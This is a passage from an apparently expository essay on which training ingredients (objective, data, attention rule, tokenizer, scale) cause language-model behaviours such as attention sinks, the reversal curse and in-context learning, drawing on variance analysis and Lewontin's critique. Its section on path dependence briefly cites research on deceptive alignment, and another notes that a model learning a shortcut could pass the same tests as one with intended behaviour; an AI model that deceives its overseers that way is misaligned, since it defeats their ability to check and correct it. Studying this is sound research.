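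Their other versions help to show why. When the team restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token's share was 45.1%, almost the same as with no gate. When the gate could close but took the same values for every input, the share was 36.4%. A head evidently needs a way to switch off for some inputs and not others.

The gate also improved the model's predictions, but losing the sink was not the only reason. A gate placed earlier, on the values that attention heads copy, lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.82, compared with 5.76 for the best gate, yet left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra flexibility that any such gate adds.

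*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* qualifies the claim that gated models are free of attention sinks. In its tests, gating reduced the attention on the strongest sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4, but the sink stayed in largely the same place, so it is safer to say that gating weakens sinks than that it removes them.

Another approach changes softmax itself. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed this weight for token i:

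max(e^(score of i) − 1, 0) ÷ (sum of |e^(score) − 1| over all visible tokens)

Tokens with negative scores get a weight of zero but still count in the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than one. For example, scores of 2, −1 and −1 give weights of 0.83, 0 and 0. If all three scores are −1, the weights are all zero and so is the head's output.

Zuhri and colleagues compared several rules in short training runs with 340 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3:

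| Attention rule | Can the head's output be near zero without a sink? | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 34.9% |
| Negative scores get zero weight, but the rest still add up to one | No | 25.6% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the sum underneath | Yes | 16.4% |
| Softmax with a learned amount added to the sum | Yes | 8.8% |
| Softmax followed by a gate | Yes | 2.0% |
| Softpick | Yes | 0.0% |

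In the second row, allowing zero weights had little effect when the remaining weights still had to add up to one, which supports the view that the fixed total is the main cause. These runs lasted only 10,000 steps, so the exact percentages may not hold for fully trained models.

The learned amount in the fourth row works much like a gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that it is equivalent to multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the exponentials of a head's scores add up to 6, one token contributes 3 of that, and the learned amount is 2. The token's weight is 3/(6 + 2) = 3/8, which is its ordinary weight of 3/6 multiplied by 6/8. If the scores drop so far that the exponentials add up to 0.1, the multiplier falls to about 0.05 and the head almost switches off. Unlike Qiu's gate, this one responds only to the head's own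 scores.

### Which released models use them

Several widely used open models have adopted these designs. According to Su and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention. Qwen says that only 10 of the 40 layers in a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 use it, while the other 30 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned amount to the softmax sum. So does DeepSeek-V4, according to the blog post *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026).

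Meituan instead added a term to LongCat-Flash's pretraining loss that discourages sinks and the extreme internal values that accompany them. A change to the objective can therefore suppress a behaviour that originates in the architecture. But Ran-Milo's theorem suggests that if a head needs a way to do nothing and softmax stays in place, penalising one sink may make the head worse at its task or lead the network to form an equivalent sink elsewhere.

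Attention sinks persist across objectives, kinds of data and position encodings, and they shrink or vanish when heads no longer have to distribute a fixed total of attention. Together, both results make the case for softmax as the root cause stronger than most attributions in this field. Attributing sinks to transformers in general would be too broad, since Qwen3.5's gated layers and Softpick models are transformers too.

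### Behaviour that comes from the tokenizer

The tokenizer's small effect on loss-to-loss curves is compatible with the common view that tokenizers cause spelling mistakes. None of the nine test sets in Mayilvahanan's study is mainly about spelling or written arithmetic, and a failure confined to such tasks would barely change the average. All the tokenizers in the study also hide the letters inside common words, so switching between them wouldn't have fixed the mistakes.

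A model with such a tokenizer has to learn the spelling of a common word as a fact about the token, for example from dictionaries or from passages that write words out letter by letter. It should therefore make more mistakes on tokens that the training text rarely spells out. On this account, the tokenizer causes the mistakes, but their frequency depends on the data. A character-level tokenizer would give the model the letters but might not stop the miscounting, since the models in Dai and Fan's tests also lost count of repeated symbols, which involve no difficult spelling.

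Long addition raises a similar problem. Suppose a tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and the sum is 6250400 + 5125300 = 11375700. The network receives 625|040|0 and 512|530|0 and has to produce 113|757|00. The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its groups don't line up with theirs. The middle group, 757, is the sum of 504 and 253, each of which is split between two groups in the input. Cutting from the right gives 6|250|400 and 5|125|300, with the answer 11|375|700, and each group is the sum of the two groups in the same place, apart from any carrying. The loss, the network and the digits are the same in both cases. If the tokenizer causes the errors, they should be more common when the answer is longer than the numbers being added, and cutting from the right should remove most of the difference.

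Anyone can run a version of this test by changing the prompt instead of retraining the model. Adding commas to a number usually makes the tokenizer split it in the conventional places, and putting spaces between letters usually gives each letter its own token. If accuracy rises, the tokenizer was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because words spelled this way are rare in training text and models do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

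The evidence from models retrained with different tokenizers is less specific. Loss barely predicted how well Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 networks did on school word problems, so a developer choosing a tokenizer can't rely on loss to predict how well the model will do arithmetic. But word problems also test reading, so the result doesn't show how the tokenizers affected the answers.

### Behaviour that changes with size

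Model size didn't shift the loss-to-loss curves, but it affected how far models moved from simple word statistics. In Michaelov's study, small and large models ended up following the longer word sequences about equally closely, but the small ones stayed closer to the frequencies of single words and short sequences. In the largest models, the three heuristics together explained less as training went on, while scores on standard benchmarks rose above those of smaller models. The researchers suggest that small models may lack the capacity to learn more complex relations between words.

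This might be an effect of loss more than of size. A larger model usually reaches a lower loss, and Du's models with equal losses performed about equally well whatever their size. Researchers could test this by comparing a small model with a larger one stopped early at the same loss. If the small model still followed word frequency more closely, size would have an effect separate from loss.

Larger models keep some preference for common text. Even late in training, the models in Michaelov's study gave frequent words more probability than the longer sequences justified. The paper also cites studies in which bigger models with more training data still chose common phrases when those phrases were wrong, sometimes more often than smaller models did. Similarly, o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4 at decoding ciphers but no less sensitive to the probability of the answer.

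Size can also change how much a new architecture appears to hurt performance. With 340 million parameters, Softpick's final training loss was within 0.004 of ordinary softmax's, and the two predicted the last word of a passage about equally well (36.2% against 36.3%). With 1.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss grew to 0.12, and Softpick scored 43.5% on the same test, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger models also trained on twice as much text, and Zuhri and colleagues used the same settings for Softpick as for softmax. But a developer who tested only the smaller pair would have concluded that Softpick removes attention sinks with almost no loss in performance.

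## Dividing credit among ingredients that interact

Replacing softmax with Softpick barely changed the loss of a small model but raised the loss of a larger one by 0.12, so no single number describes its effect on loss. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of changing one ingredient depends on the setting of another. Bursty data also interacts with architecture. It produced in-context learning far more reliably in transformers than in recurrent networks. When ingredients interact, it may not be possible to say how much of a behaviour is due to the objective.

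### A two-by-two example

Suppose a laboratory trains four models, combining each of two objectives with each of two corpora, and scores them from 0 to 100 on some behaviour:

| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Objective 2 | 20 | 20 |

Replacing objective 1 with objective 2 lowers the score by 60 points on corpus 1 and doesn't change it on corpus 2. The average drop is 30 points if the two corpora are equally common, and 54 if corpus 1 makes up 90% of cases. Both averages are correct, but any replacement a developer could make would lower the score by either 60 points or zero.

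Adding up the separate effects doesn't work either. Changing either the objective or the corpus of the model that scores 80 lowers its score by 60 points, but changing both also lowers it by 60, not 120. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule divides such a total by adding the ingredients one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Whichever ingredient is added second raises the score from 20 to 80, so each gets a credit of 30 points. These credits add up to 60, but they don't predict the effect of replacing only the objective, which lowers the score by the full 60 points.

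Researchers often ask instead how much of the variation among models each ingredient explains. The usual measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the four models are equally common, the mean score is 35 and the variance is 675. Models with objective 1 average 50 and models with objective 2 average 20, so each group is 15 points from the mean and the objective accounts for 15², or 225, a third of the total. By the same calculation, the corpus accounts for another third, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third.

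These shares depend on which models are counted, even though the four scores stay the same:

| Models counted | Objective | Corpus | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Corpus 1 in 90% of models, objectives equally common | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Objective 1 in 99% of models, corpora equally common | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Objective 1 in every model, corpora equally common | 0% | 100% | 0% |

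The last two rows most resemble today's language models. Anyone who studied only those rows would find that the objective explains almost nothing and hardly interacts with the corpus, although replacing the objective would still lower the score on corpus 1 by 60 points.

The unit of measurement can also create or remove an interaction. If the four scores were 40, 20, 20 and 10, changing the objective would lower the score by 20 points on one corpus and 10 on the other. But it would halve the score on both, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. No change of units removes the interaction in the main example, because there the objective affects the score on one corpus but not the other.

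### Lewontin's objection

Biologists have long argued about the same problem, with genes and environment in place of objective and data. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that dividing the credit usually makes no sense. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to split a man's height into a part measured in inches that his genes supplied and another that came from his environment.

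Geneticists had tried to avoid this by dividing up the variation in a population instead:

deviation from the mean = genetic effect + environmental effect + interaction + error

Lewontin replied that this answers a different question. The genetic effect is an average over the environments found in one population, and the environmental effect is an average over its genes, so the result holds only for that population. The genetic share may be small because the genes hardly affect the trait or because everyone carries the same important genes, and nobody can tell which from the variance.

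The shares also don't predict how the total variance will change when someone removes a source of variation. Lewontin pointed out that holding one cause fixed can increase the total variance rather than reduce it, and this can happen in the two-by-two example. With all four models equally common, the variance is 675. If every laboratory adopted objective 1, half the models would score 80 and half 20, and the variance would rise to 900. If every laboratory adopted objective 2, it would fall to zero.

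He mainly disputed the belief that a highly heritable trait is hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, he noted, nobody could treat inherited metabolic disorders.

Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait for every combination of genes and environment. He plotted one from older data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, with a line for each genotype. Many of the lines crossed, so a genotype that did better than another at one temperature could do worse at another temperature.

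Lewontin accepted that the shares of variance reflect causes in one case, when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. But a small interaction in one population is weak evidence for this, because the population may cover only a narrow range of conditions. In the third row of the table above, the interaction accounts for just 1% of the variance, although the objective's whole effect depends on the corpus. Lewontin ended by suggesting that geneticists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Freese (2006) wrote in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, a commentary on the reprint, that several of Lewontin's correct observations were still under-appreciated.

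### Comparing causes without dividing the credit

The behaviour needs every ingredient, but the ingredients may not all matter equally. Waters (2007) makes a similar argument about genes in *Causes that Make a Difference*. He accepts that the rest of the cell is just as necessary for producing a trait, but argues that the causes are still not on a par.

Philosophers have proposed several properties for telling causes apart, including specificity, stability and proportionality (*Causal selection in context*, 2025). Specificity and stability are the most useful here. A cause is specific if its many possible settings lead to many different outcomes. For example, a biologist can get a cell to make any of a huge range of proteins by rewriting the letters of a gene, whereas tampering with the enzyme that copies the gene mainly affects whether and how quickly the cell makes the protein.

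By this standard, the data is a much more specific cause of what a language model learns than the objective is. Replacing baseball articles with baking articles changes thousands of details in the text the model can produce. The choice between next-token prediction and masking has few options and doesn't determine which details the model learns, even if the model could not learn them without some objective.

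Stability concerns whether an effect persists when the surrounding conditions change. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, contrasts two ways of breaking a bottle. If Suzy's rock hits it, the bottle breaks in almost any weather and at any time of day. Suzy could also break it by scratching her nose, but only if Billy has promised to throw a rock when she does. Woodward calls the first relationship insensitive and the second sensitive. He also gives the example of a gene variant that produces a certain trait only if the developing organism is kept between 15°C and 18°C in its first week.

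To judge stability, someone must again choose which range of conditions to count and how much weight to give each. Woodward accepts that these choices partly reflect people's interests, and his answer is to state the conditions explicitly. Two people may disagree about whether a steel barrier in front of the bottle is too far-fetched to consider but still agree that it would stop the rock. Likewise, "objective 1 adds 60 points on corpus 1 and nothing on corpus 2" is true however common the two corpora are.

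### What is different about training

Lewontin thought norms of reaction for complex human traits were impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. The comparison with genetics fails here, since researchers can train the same network with any combination of ingredients they can afford.

In Xu's experiments on repeated text, the better objective depended on weight decay, so the lines in a norm of reaction plot would cross. The masked diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower than the next-token model's at the usual weight decay but 0.06 higher at the tuned value. Averaging the two differences would put diffusion ahead by 0.11, which doesn't match the result at either setting.

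However, a full table for five ingredients with three settings each would take 243 training runs, before any repeats. Repeats matter more for interactions than for simple effects, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and so includes the random error of four runs. If chance moves a single model's score by about 1 point, it moves a difference between two models by about 1.4 points and an interaction by about 2.

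Small implementation details can also produce a false interaction. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing some position-related parts of attention changed the benefit of a data treatment. The researchers used the same random seed for both networks, but the smaller one drew its random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 weight blocks they shared had different starting values. After the researchers copied the starting weights across, the estimated interaction went from −0.69 to +0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The smaller network still performed worse overall.

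Some cells of the table can't exist. Ordinary next-token prediction needs a causal mask, so researchers can't test every objective with every attention pattern.

### Regression across released models

Looking for patterns among existing models takes less compute than training new ones. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded features of each model's architecture, such as the number of layers and the type of position encoding, and of its training data, such as the proportions of code, web pages and books. Few developers publish their training text, so the researchers also generated between 5,000 and 10,000 passages from each model with an empty prompt, and used these to estimate what it had been trained on.

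They then used decision trees to predict each model's benchmark scores, at first from the numbers of parameters and training tokens alone. Adding other features reduced the average error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, always guessing the median score gave an average error of 15.7 percentage points. Using scale alone reduced this to 6.0, and adding the other features reduced it to 5.1.

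Those numbers are not the separate shares of scale and everything else, because scale entered the regression first and so gets the credit for anything that tends to accompany it. If the developers of larger models also chose better data, the regression attributes part of the benefit of that data to scale.

The most useful result was that models with more code in their training data wrote better programs but did worse on several language tasks. A share of 15–25% code seemed to balance the two. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues checked this and a finding about web text by training their own 460-million-parameter models. The results mostly matched the predictions, though one measure of truthfulness didn't follow the expected pattern. It makes more sense to use regression to choose experiments than to replace them.

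Regression can't separate the effects of choices that developers always make together. Suppose only two of the four models in the earlier example existed: objective 1 with corpus 1, scoring 80, and objective 2 with corpus 2, scoring 20. Giving the objective credit for all 60 points would fit these scores perfectly, but so would giving the corpus all the credit or dividing it between them in any proportion. These divisions differ only in their predictions for the two missing models, which are the ones a developer would need to know about. Adding more models with the same two combinations wouldn't show which division is right.

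The ingredients of real models are less tightly bundled, but models still share many of them. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the code for 48 architectures that joined a widely used model library in 2025. In 39 of them, at least two of the three core parts came from another model, most often Llama, although this partly reflects how the library's programmers write code. Türkoğlu also studied 40 technical reports, which made 73 claims about new architectures or training methods. Only 19 of these claims came with a controlled comparison, while 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too and 34 with no comparison.

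Liu, Bertsch and colleagues warn that their sample probably reflects which models developers chose to release, and which designs and datasets were popular at the time. Comparing models within one family avoids some of this bias. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates the effect of scale using families that come in many sizes but keep the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of training data. The effect of the objective is harder to isolate this way because matched suites like Ettin are rare.

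### Evidence from vision models

Vision researchers can compare more varied training objectives, such as labelling photographs, recognising how far an image has been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) used 224 models to test whether architecture, objective and training images affect how well a network's internal activity predicts responses in the brain. Their controlled comparisons varied each factor separately.

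Many of the models predicted the brain about equally well, even though their internal representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suspect that the standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible. If so, these methods could miss an ingredient's effect and make the ingredient seem unimportant.

A study of neurons in monkeys gives some support to this worry. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples*, found that neural networks predicted responses well at 85% of recording sites for natural images, but at only 38% for artificial patterns. A network's depth and width, and one learning method, substantially affected how well its predictions carried over to the artificial patterns.

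Varying one ingredient at a time also leaves combinations untested. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* compares 19 architectures trained on one task, and then one architecture trained on nine tasks. The design is clean but covers at most 28 of the 171 possible combinations. In the two-by-two example, a researcher who started from the model scoring 80 and changed one ingredient at a time would conclude that objective and corpus both matter a lot, while one who started from objective 2 and corpus 2 would conclude that neither matters.

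Even a large comparison can give a different result depending on which models it includes. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), vision transformers at first seemed to match human behaviour better than convolutional networks. The difference vanished when the researchers considered only recent architectures, apparently because many older convolutional networks benefit less from large datasets. They couldn't determine whether the training method mattered, because it was strongly correlated with dataset size.

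### Necessary, sufficient, or most of the variation

"It comes from the objective" can mean at least three things, and the two-by-two example gives a different verdict on each:

| Claim about objective 1 | Verdict in the example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for a high score | True | A high score with another objective |
| It is sufficient for a high score | False, because it scores 20 on corpus 2 | A low score with objective 1 |
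| It explains most of the variation | Depends on the models counted, from 0% to 82% in the cases above | A smaller share among the models in question |

The first verdict covers only the two objectives tested, and a third might do just as well.

Researchers can easily mistake a sufficient mechanism for a necessary one. Some had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of a network influence earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary. If a network with feedback solves a task, that shows only that such a network can solve it, so researchers have to try networks without feedback to test whether it is necessary.

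The attention sinks in BERT show that next-token prediction isn't necessary for sinks to form. The chess model didn't benefit from correctly paired examples, which suggests that next-token prediction isn't sufficient for in-context learning. Neither result measures how much of the variation among models the objective explains.

Which claim matters depends on the decision. A company that expects to keep buying next-token models needs to know whether that objective is sufficient to produce the behaviour across the training recipes it is likely to encounter. A laboratory that wants to remove the behaviour by switching objectives needs to know whether next-token prediction is necessary for it. The share of variation does not establish either sufficiency or necessity.

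All 92 models in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* were trained to predict the next token, so the objective could explain none of the differences in their scores, even if it was necessary for every ability measured. Scale varied by a factor of 10,000 and explained a great deal. If masked diffusion models became common enough to make up a tenth of such a sample, the objective could explain some of the variation. In the two-by-two example, moving a tenth of the models from objective 1 to objective 2 raises the share of the variation that the objective explains from zero to 9%, although for each corpus, the effect of changing the objective is the same as before.

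## Ways of classifying the roots of a finding

Many findings do not fit well under either "objective" or "recipe". Researchers have proposed finer classifications, mostly for purposes other than attribution, and each implies a prediction about which findings will last. In-context learning, the reversal curse and attention sinks are useful for comparing these classifications because they responded very differently when researchers changed the data, the objective and the attention rule.

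### A list of components

In 2019 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues proposed describing learning systems, including brains, by their objective, learning rule and architecture. The learning rule is whatever changes the connections, which in a language model is the optimiser. A list used to attribute findings must also include data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses architecture, data, task and learning rule. Its "task" is the objective, and its learning rule includes the random starting weights and settings such as the learning rate.

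On this list, in-context learning belongs mainly under data, the reversal curse under objective and attention sinks under architecture. This implies that a finding will last as long as developers keep the component it belongs to.

A finding often needs more than one heading, though. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the position of a sink depended strongly on the loss function and the data. Whether sinks appeared at all depended on the attention rule. Models with up to a billion parameters formed none when the researchers replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. Whether a sink forms and where it forms are therefore questions with different answers, and anyone using the list should split a finding into such questions before sorting it.

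The tokenizer and scale have no clear place on the list. A tokenizer changes both the units of the data and the size of the network's vocabulary, while scale includes the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of updates. The list also doesn't show interactions, such as the one between bursty data and architecture that affects in-context learning.

### Objective and data as one task

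Another option is to merge objective and data into a single category, the task, which covers what the model has to predict, from what, and how often. McCoy and colleagues come close to this when they ask what problem a model was trained to solve. Everything else, such as the architecture and the optimiser, concerns how the model solves the task.

Treating the objective and the data as a single root, the task, makes several findings easier to classify. Counting a text four times in the loss sets the same task as putting four copies of it in the corpus, so there is no need to decide which of them changes the objective. Reversed copies of the text and random masking can both repair the reversal curse. The first usually counts as data and the second as an objective, but both make the model predict A from B, so this scheme treats them as versions of one repair. In-context learning also belongs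 under the task, because it helps only when earlier items in a sequence make later ones easier to predict. Attention sinks fall outside the task, since they appear in models trained on very different tasks.

The forecast is that in-context learning and the reversal curse will last until developers change the training task, whatever network they use. Jeon's experiment with position encodings is a counterexample, because reverse accuracy changed greatly even though the task stayed the same.

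The merged heading also hides how much work each repair takes, which is what a developer most needs to know. Adding reversed facts to the fine-tuning data takes little work, while switching to a masked objective means training a different kind of model. The scheme cannot be used to determine whether next-token prediction would produce the same behaviour on other data, because a different corpus is by definition a different task.

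### The structure of the data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give data the largest role in *You Are What You Eat*. In their account, training turns patterns in the data into structure inside the model, and that structure shapes how the model behaves on new inputs. "Deeper" patterns, which explain more of the variation in the data, should produce structures that a model learns more readily and keeps more stably. For example, small transformers learn to match nested brackets only after learning short word sequences.

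Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mainly argue that networks with equal loss can still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They attribute such differences to the networks' internal algorithms, which tests on familiar inputs won't reveal. This matters to them for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, because a model that has learned the intended behaviour and one that has learned a shortcut could pass the same tests.

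Something other than the loss must then select among the candidates. The paper turns to singular learning theory, a statistical theory developed by Sumio Watanabe, in which simplicity competes with accuracy. For a simple solution and a more accurate but more complex one, the theory gives approximately:

log-odds of the simple solution = (its advantage in complexity) × log n − (its extra loss) × n

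Here n is the number of training examples, and a solution counts as simpler if it lies in a broader, flatter region of the loss. Suppose the simple solution has an extra loss of 0.01 nats and an advantage in complexity of 50. With 10,000 examples, the log-odds are 461 − 100 = 361, strongly in favour of the simple solution. With 100,000 examples they are 576 − 1,000 = −424, and the accurate one wins. The switch comes at about 54,500 examples. Below that number, the theory favours the simple solution even though the accurate one fits the data better. (The figures are invented.)

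The theory describes Bayesian inference, not ordinary training, so the formula is only a guide. It matches one experiment cited in the paper. In that experiment, transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt first approached a general solution and later settled on a more complex one that memorised the training rules. Wurgaft's urn models made the same switch.

Under this scheme, in-context learning comes from the variety of tasks in the data, and the reversal curse comes from text that gives facts in only one order. A laboratory that changes its architecture but keeps its data should therefore see most of the same findings. Mayilvahanan's loss curves changed much more with the data than with the architecture, which supports this prediction as an average tendency. Attention sinks don't fit the scheme, although their position does.

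The scheme overstates how much the data alone determines. Networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate but differ in structure. The paper relies on a preference for simple solutions to choose between them, but what counts as simple depends on the architecture as well as the data. The paper also uses "data" so broadly that almost any change to training counts as a change to the data. For example, it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has its own objective, among the methods that modify the effective data distribution. The same one-order text gives different results with left-to-right prediction and random masking, so it is misleading to attribute that difference to data.

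### What different systems have in common

A classification can also start from agreement between models. Simon and colleagues review evidence that very different systems end up alike, and they sort it into three kinds:

- *Shared inductive biases.* Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when the computing power, data and training recipe match. Image generators built on different architectures can even produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.
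- *Shared structure in data.* Word frequencies follow a similar power law in many natural and artificial languages, and images and sound recordings have statistical regularities in common.
- *Shared representations.* The internal activity of separately trained networks can be similar even when they differ in starting weights, architecture, dataset or objective, and the similarity tends to grow with size and performance.

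Simon and colleagues reason that a behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on features those systems share. On this reasoning, the more widely shared a finding is, the longer it should last. In-context learning fits the category of shared structure in data. The reversal curse is much weaker in masked models, so it is common to one family of systems rather than universal.

Counting the systems that show a finding can't distinguish a deep regularity from the effect of a component that all of them copied. For example, the systems known to have attention sinks, including the mixture-of-experts models added by Su and colleagues, all use softmax attention. The sinks may look universal only because the systems share that component.

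The boldest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, they converge towards one shared representation, whether they learn from text or images. Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. For example, suppose the distance from "cat" to "dog" is 1 in two models, but the distance from "cat" to "ferry" is 5 in one and 20 in the other. Both models place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "ferry", so a measure based on nearest neighbours shows perfect agreement, while one that compares the distances themselves shows a difference.

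Two papers from 2026 disagree about what convergence remains after correcting the measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that the score unrelated networks get by chance depends on their width, and that picking the best match among many layers inflates the score of deep networks. After correcting for both, it found little evidence that the overall geometry converges, although agreement about nearest neighbours remained significant. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* replies that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. In its tests, relations between items converge at both small and large scales, generally more so in more capable models, but the convergence weakens as distances are required to match more closely.

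According to both papers, relations between neighbours are the safest thing to expect in a new model. This helps in comparing representations, but it doesn't show what a model can do. Two networks could both represent a person's name as close to the title of their film, but only one might be able to produce the name when given the title.

### High and low path dependence

The schemes so far assume that a given set of ingredients leads to a given result. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which described two possibilities. If path dependence is high, training runs can produce very different models depending on what each happened to learn early. If it is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution.

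Hubinger had evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and reinforcement learning often succeeds in one run and fails in the next. For low path dependence, small networks that spend a long time memorising sums can eventually learn the exact algorithm, a phenomenon known as grokking. Training also gives consistent results in some ambiguous cases. If every training example of one shape is blue and every example of another is red, a network could sort them by shape or by colour, and Hubinger says it always sorts by colour. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence and described the two as ends of a continuum.

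*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a follow-up post, separates eight properties that the term "path dependence" combines, including variation between runs, sensitivity to small changes in the set-up and whether early circuits survive. It then reduces these to two practical questions: how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how well one run predicts another. The answers may differ. In Singh's experiments, in-context learning appeared and later faded, so a test halfway through training would have been misleading about the finished model, even if separate runs closely resembled each other.

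Larger experiments have since varied the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across runs, with a few outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale internal organisation in four runs of a small model.

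Agreement between runs varies, however. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far models' next-token probabilities differed across seeds. The models converged sharply early in training and then diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly reconverged, and did so faster the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did. Models agreed more on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Most benchmark scores varied greatly, even when the data came in the same order every time, while perplexity was relatively stable.

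Path dependence seems low for the loss and for common words, and higher for particular skills. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites evidence that trained language models can retain a fingerprint of their random seed.

Attention sinks have the lowest path dependence of the three findings, since Ran-Milo's proof for softmax models holds regardless of the training procedure. The reversal curse also seems to have low path dependence, because it recurred across model sizes, model families and training settings. The evidence on in-context learning is mixed. Recurrent networks acquired it only with lucky settings, but according to a comment on the follow-up post, the circuits that repeat earlier patterns in transformers form at about the same point in training across a range of sizes and architectures.

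If path dependence is low, a finding from one laboratory should hold for another laboratory's similar model; otherwise, each model has to be tested separately. Even perfect agreement between runs doesn't show whether a finding comes from the objective, the data, the architecture or scale. For example, every left-to-right run can show the reversal curse, and changing the objective can still remove it.

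### Selection theorems

Some structure might be necessary for good performance, in which case neither the path nor the architecture would matter. *Selection Theorems* (2021), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, proposes looking for proofs that a structure is necessary in this way. A selection theorem states what kind of agent a process such as evolution, market competition or machine learning will favour in a broad class of environments. His main example is the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Wentworth says that neither their assumptions nor the kind of agent they describe is quite right for real systems.

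An enthusiastic review compares selection theorems to a result about sorting. No method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items can beat a certain speed in the worst case, whatever computer runs it. The reviewer expects selection theorems to hold across changes of architecture and training method in the same way. The comparison also shows their limit, because the sorting result doesn't apply to methods that sort without comparing pairs.

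Recent theorems are more precise. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that agents must learn a model of their environment to pursue goals with some flexibility. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the assumptions, so that an agent need only do well on average and may act partly at random. His method turns predictions into bets. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time, and before trying it 10 times the agent must bet on "at most k successes" or "more than k". A perfect bettor chooses "more" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most" when k is 3 or higher. An outsider can estimate the success rate by counting the three "more" bets, subtracting a half and dividing by 10, which gives 25%. With 100 attempts, the same calculation gives 29.5%. An agent that bets this well must represent the success rate internally.

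The theorem constrains an agent more when its mistakes forfeit more success. If one bet wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, always choosing the worse one forfeits 89% of the achievable success, so an agent that forfeits less than 5% can make that mistake less than 6% of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, even an agent that is always wrong forfeits only 4%, which is within that limit. Nayebi concludes more generally that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish between states that its goals never test. He also proves that, under further assumptions, any two agents with almost no avoidable loss must draw the same distinctions relevant to their decisions, though they may encode them differently.

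These theorems concern agents that act, but the same reasoning applies to the three findings. Ordinary text that states a fact in only one order never requires a model to complete "B is ___", so a model can reach low loss without learning to do so. Low loss does require in-context learning if prompts that need it are common enough in the data, and Reizinger's proof covers the case where they are too rare. Ran-Milo's theorem on attention sinks has the same form, but it assumes softmax, so it no longer applies if the architecture replaces softmax.

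Anything necessary for good performance should last through every change of method, as long as the task still tests it. This prediction leaves out much of what people study, because many odd behaviours aren't necessary for anything. Good performance also doesn't guarantee the structure an observer hopes for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) adapted trained models to small artificial datasets generated from a postulated model of the world, and examined how the trained models extrapolated. In several domains, models that excelled at their original prediction task showed no tendency to extrapolate according to that world model. This is compatible with the theorems if good prediction on the original task never required the world model.

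### How densely the objective grades outputs

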